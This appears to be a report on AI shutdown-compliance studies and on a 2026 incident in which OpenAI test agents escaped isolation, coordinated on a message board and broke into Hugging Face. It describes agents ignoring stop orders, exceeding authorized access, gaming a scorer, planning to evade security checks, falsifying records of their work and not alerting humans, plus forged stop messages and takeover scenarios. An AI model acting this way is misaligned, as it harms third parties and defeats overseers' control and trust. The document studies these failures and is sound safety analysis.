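The planted orders show why operators can't simply train agents to stop whenever a message tells them to. Suppose an agent can't distinguish genuine orders from forged ones and obeys 90 percent of all stop messages. It will ignore one genuine order in ten and let forgers halt it nine times in ten. If its developers teach it to obey only half of all stop messages, both forgers and the operator will succeed less often in stopping it. The agent can obey more genuine orders and fewer forged ones only if something distinguishes them.

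Biyani and colleagues conclude that, without a way to check who sent a shutdown request, "agents trade one failure for the other". Gemini, for example, obeyed nearly all genuine requests but also stopped for 26 of the 32 planted ones, while Qwen ignored every planted request and almost half the genuine ones.

But their data also suggest that the choice is less stark. The planted message was always a copy of the overseer's order. Kimi and DeepSeek obeyed that order every time it came from the operator, but stopped for only 5 of the 32 planted copies. Fable disobeyed the genuine order 4 percent of the time and stopped for one planted copy. These models could evidently use other clues, such as whether the message appeared inside a data file. However, the samples are small, with 50 genuine orders and 32 planted ones per model, and a skilled forger would try to remove such clues.

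A signature is a much better clue because a forger can't produce one without the secret key. But Biyani and colleagues tested it only on genuine requests, and on the two benchmarks every check that the system accepted came back as verified. They found that most models obey more reliably when they can confirm an order, but they didn't measure how many would obey a forged one without checking it. GPT-5.6 Sol would be an interesting model to test with forgeries, because it confirmed only 7 percent of the Terminal-Bench requests and obeyed nearly all of them.

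### Whether the models recognized a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, or worse if it treats resistance as the goal of the test. In the DeepMind team's version of the maths test, Gemini 2.5 Pro considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge in a third of its non-compliant runs. When warned that a shutdown might come, it failed to comply in only a few runs, but it considered this possibility in 89 percent of them. Because the problems were so easy, the model may have treated getting around the shutdown as the actual puzzle.

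Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before the shutdown request, the developer sessions averaged 0.43, while the two benchmarks averaged 0.92 and 0.97. When the request and the agent's response were included, the average for the developer sessions rose to 0.79 and the benchmark averages hardly changed. The request's unusual commands and signature apparently made real work look like a test.

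The same judges gave an average score of 0.81 to a separate set of transcripts from ordinary use, so the developer sessions looked about as natural as ordinary use, which makes their score of 0.79 less damaging. But the judges rated how the transcripts looked from outside and also saw what happened after the request, so their scores don't show what the tested agents believed.

Four of the seven models never disobeyed on SWE-chat, the most realistic of the three sources. If models obeyed only because they recognized a test, they would probably disobey more on SWE-chat than on the two obvious benchmarks, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. The overall disobedience rate on SWE-chat was higher than on SWE-bench but lower than on Terminal-Bench. The interfaces and scoring rules also differed, so the comparison can't establish whether recognizing a test explains the models' obedience.

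### Thorstad's four objections

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future models probably will too unless developers intervene. But he doesn't think this is much reason to expect resistance when an AI system is about to cause a catastrophe. He gives four reasons, all based on the maths test, and ShutdownMod affects each one differently.

His first reason is that the models weren't about to cause a catastrophe, or even significant harm. This objection still stands. An agent that finishes a software fix against orders has done something wrong but not terrible, and its behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if people warned it that lives were at stake. The blackmail scenario did involve serious harm, but only to a fictional person, and the model had hardly any other option. However, an agent that ignores a stop order over a minor repair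 doesn't treat such orders as decisive, and this matters because operators often have to stop a system before they can explain what is wrong.

Thorstad also warns against drawing broad conclusions from one study of one task. ShutdownMod weakens this objection considerably because it found some non-compliance in every model it tested, across 150 tasks and sessions. But all of them were in software engineering, and the researchers say they don't know whether the results apply to other fields.

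Thorstad argues that the problem lay largely with Grok 4. This is fair for the results after the instructions were made clearer, but before that, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. In ShutdownMod, resistance was again concentrated in a few models, but they were different ones. Most of the failures came from Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, while Grok 4.6 was among the most obedient models. A company therefore can't avoid the problem by avoiding one developer, and it would have to test each new version.

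Thorstad's last reason is that clearer instructions removed the resistance. ShutdownMod partly supports this, because agents obeyed more often when the sender of a request was confirmed. But giving a reason wasn't enough by itself. The budget warning explained why the agent should stop, yet without signatures agents failed to obey it 31 percent of the time on Terminal-Bench, more often than any other request. The researchers did not tell the agents that shutdown came before everything else, the instruction that worked for the DeepMind team. Until someone tests that instruction in ShutdownMod, Thorstad can reasonably say that better wording might eliminate most of the remaining failures.

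### Whether resistance rises with capability

The maths test suggested that more capable models resist shutdown more, since the three most capable of the thirteen models resisted most before the researchers clarified the instructions. Resisting took some skill in that test, and a weaker model may fail to notice that the shutdown will leave its task unfinished, or may not find a way to prevent it.

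In ShutdownMod, by contrast, two of the most capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had the lowest rates in the main experiment, while Qwen 3.8 27B, a comparatively small open model, had the highest. Disobeying required no skill, because an agent only had to keep working. The test therefore measures whether a model is willing to stop and provides little evidence about its ability to prevent a shutdown.

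Biyani and colleagues also gave the plain stop order to 19 models on 50 SWE-bench tasks each, without signatures. Within several families, the older or smaller model did worse:

- **Qwen:** the 9B version of Qwen 3.5 failed to stop 78 percent of the time, and the 27B version of Qwen 3.8 failed 6 percent of the time.
- **DeepSeek:** V4 Flash failed 20 percent of the time and V4 Pro 8 percent.
- **Kimi:** K2.6 failed 16 percent of the time and K3 4 percent.
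- **Claude Opus:** version 4.5 failed 8 percent of the time, and versions 4.8 and 5 never did.

These figures may exaggerate the advantage of stronger models, because a response without a valid decision counted as a failure. A weak model that formatted its answer badly would look as if it had resisted.

Claude Sonnet 5 is hard to fit into any simple trend. It failed to stop 44 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 always stopped. An early version of Opus 4.8 was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. Such a large difference between models of similar capability from the same company suggests that training, or the way a model reads a particular prompt, can matter more than capability. Claude Fable 5 always obeyed the plain stop order in this comparison, but it failed to obey 70 percent of the unsigned budget warnings on Terminal-Bench.

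Capability might still matter most for a kind of resistance that ShutdownMod can't detect. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending a shutdown request would appear fully compliant in their tests. They also tested only goals given to the agent with its task, and think an agent that acquired a harmful goal in training might resist more. They suggest placing the shutdown mechanism inside the agent's working environment, as the maths test did, so researchers can see whether the agent interferes with it before anyone asks the agent to stop.

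## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of the AI agents OpenAI was testing left the isolated computers it had given them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The test was different from those of whether models obey shutdown requests, in which researchers choose the situation in advance.

The two fullest accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Their six days at OpenAI let them study only the events from 26 June to 13 July.

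### From an evaluation to an attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the evaluation, called ExploitGym, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI ran the models without some of the safeguards used in its public products so that the results would show their full ability. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

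According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's designers estimate that nobody can exploit 30 to 40 percent of its programs in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198.

The agents were supposed to work alone, but on 8 July one that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where others could find it. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face said they had also accessed five customer datasets, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*.

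The agents organized themselves, though not always well. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and others posted "HOLD" or "VETO" to keep their peers from interfering with a plan. But one agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to its proposal and took the silence as consent.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI described the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of them were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored their answers. Within hours of the first messages, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. But they inferred from the published ExploitGym paper that the scorer would also check how each agent had got its flag and reject any that it hadn't earned. They were looking for something at Hugging Face that would help them fool this check.

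OpenAI's version of the evaluation had no such check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks, so the attack gained them nothing.

Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify why 100 agents joined the attack during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' work, and 66 in login details or shared infrastructure. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely. They also noticed that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful. This resembles the resource gathering that Omohundro predicted.

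Many agents recognized that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, and paused. When a third agent wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline, the hesitant agent treated this as authorization. Some agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive steps to stop others from transferring private data. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began soon joined it.

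Training may have encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that attempts to search for hidden files and evaluation code had become more common as the run went on. The training had reinforced these attempts. If OpenAI is right, when the agents faced impossible tasks, they cheated in ways the model had already learned.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

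Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert flagged strange activity in OpenAI's own systems, and a day later the two companies compared evidence and concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident.

The dates in the table come from both reports and from Fortune (2026), which reported that OpenAI first disclosed the message board at a conference on 5 August.

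| What the agents did | Began | When people noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared messages and reached the internet during training | 12 May | Late May | By 5 August |
| Took administrator control of an internal service | 26 June | Partly on 27 June, fully on 5 July | By 26 August |
| Attacked Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face by 13 July, OpenAI on 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
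| Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | 19 July | 19 July | By 5 August |

OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had attacked another company, the kind of delay Wiener had warned about. The earlier rows are more troubling, because people at OpenAI saw warning signs and didn't act on them adequately. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. When the agents' activity caused an outage a week later, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and erased the messages. It restarted the evaluations on 7 July, and by the next day agents had created a new board.

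The leaders who handled the outage hadn't understood that agents were communicating with one another, although an internal team had seen them do so in May. Better instruments alone wouldn't have been enough, because someone also had to recognize what the existing ones showed and tell the people who could suspend the agents.

OpenAI already used AI monitors to read its models' written reasoning, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitoring for this behaviour, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how well the monitors would handle new kinds of behaviour.

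The company now requires such monitoring whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or evaluation. On 27 June the run had continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Even afterwards, Wijk and colleagues found it hard to establish what had happened. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, most of them far too long to read in full, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although it was one of the models involved. The model made mistakes that a careful person probably wouldn't have made, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators didn't catch it lying but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.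 Agents had also falsified parts of about 7 percent of the records. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

The public depends on companies to disclose such incidents. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack. According to SGGP, the lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but made only 27 public.

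### How people stopped the agents

The attack lost most of its force before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that some unrelated process ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some agents had turned to OpenAI's own systems and kept working on them until OpenAI responded to the alert of 19 July.

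OpenAI then stopped the active evaluations, and on 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. But on 29 July it found and shut down one more version that was still running. OpenAI needed nine days to find everything it wanted to stop, even though the models were on its own computers.

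People stopped the agents, so this wasn't a loss of control in the strict sense. OpenAI and its critics often use the phrase more loosely, for any case in which agents escape their limits. These agents were easier to stop than the courier company's only planner would be, because nobody relied on their work.

OpenAI then took a more expensive step and suspended part of the training of the models it intended to release. At the end of August, its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l'AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti* reports that the first pause lasted two weeks, and that OpenAI stopped training again in late September after another agent got past its restrictions and reached the internet. Work resumed on 1 October. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it was again training its most advanced models, now without internet access, according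 to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These decisions are evidence that a leading company can halt valuable work when it sees a reason to, at least for a few weeks.

### Whether the agents resisted correction

Some of these agents agreed to give up their own runs for the group, although Omohundro had predicted that capable agents would protect themselves. The agents wanted to try experiments that might crash the agent that carried them out, so coordinators looked for volunteers, preferably with little time left. One agent that still had a very large budget agreed to end its run early and wrote, "Sacrifice rational." Another reasoned, "We should obey collective."

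Many of the volunteers believed they had already ruined their own chances of passing, so they may have thought they had little to lose. Bostrom's version of the argument, in which the goal matters more than any one copy, fits these agents better than Omohundro's because they shared the goal of fooling the scorer.

The agents did try to get around automated controls. Wijk and colleagues found that they often planned how to evade security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. At least a fifth were interested in altering the records of their own work, but in every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated purpose was to deceive the scorer.

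The investigators found very little reasoning about how to deceive people. In the clearest examples, agents gave harmless-sounding descriptions to harmful material they had uploaded. One agent considered keeping a method to itself, partly because someone might fix the flaw that made it possible. But no agent tried to warn a human about the attack, and a search of all the records found at most six that considered it. One reason they gave for not doing so was that reporting such things wasn't their task.

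When Hugging Face cut off their access, the agents quoted in the investigation didn't retaliate. One guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover, and another told the message board that its login no longer worked. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account of the incident, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring what it could do.

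This behavior looks more like pursuing a task than resisting correction. But companies intervene partly through automated checks, so agents that plan around those checks weaken a company's control whether or not they are thinking about people. The courier agent did the same when it reissued cancelled routes. The agents may also have said little about deceiving people because people rarely obstructed them. The incident doesn't show whether the agents would have obeyed an order to stop, because OpenAI ended the runs from outside. The shutdown tests are better evidence of that.

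### A warning or a failure of containment

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the heads of OpenAI and xAI called for slower AI development. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the method of training models on human preferences, went further in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

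*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He also saw "material risk" within six to 18 months, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

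His argument starts from the kind of behaviour OpenAI found in its training runs. Training rewards high scores, so models learn to pursue them and sometimes cheat to get them. If developers punish the cheating, models may learn to cheat more cleverly. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) summarizes Christiano's view that the July attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and weren't trying to take over completely.

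He also thinks that people might struggle to stop more capable systems even if they knew about them. Such a system could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting aims against one another, he said in remarks quoted in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not be able to tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame.

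The incident supports the first part of this argument better than the last. Agents pursuing a score cooperated, gathered access and ignored limits they understood. But overpowering a government would require much greater ability than evading a security check, as well as the two things Christiano says were missing. He acknowledges that he has no mathematical model of the risk and that any figure is a subjective opinion, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three.

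In February, the International AI Safety Report had judged that AI systems weren't yet capable enough for a loss of control. The July attack is compatible with that judgement, since people still shut the agents down, although the agents had coordinated on a scale that surprised their developer. But the report assessed the systems of early 2026, and its conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to later ones.

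Others see the incident mainly as a failure of containment. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security advisory firm IANS treated it as a failure to respond to warnings. California's attorney general argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly tested risky models in an insecure environment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the lawsuit's description but called the incident a complete mistake, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). He said the company had moved a quarter of its product engineers to safety work.

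The best evidence for this reading is an experiment that OpenAI ran afterwards. When it gave its models the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. That suggests existing safeguards could have prevented most of the misconduct, as Kapoor and Narayanan also think. However, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven of 700 attackers, and in July one agent was enough to start the message board that the others used.

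The second escape, in September, makes it harder to consider the problem fixed. OpenAI had already strengthened its isolated test environments and its monitoring, but a configuration error let the agent through. According to TecnoAndroid, OpenAI now accepts that its models can find weaknesses in even the most secure test environments. It therefore trains them in an offline imitation of the internet, with copies of web pages and its own search index. Anthropic had moved to offline training shortly before.

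This should protect outsiders while a model is in training, though the model may learn less than it would from the real internet. The risk remains once customers give the finished agent real access. Altman argues that some dangers appear only when a system is used in the outside world, so companies must release their systems gradually and learn from what happens. This will work only if companies notice problems and act on them much sooner than OpenAI did between May and July.
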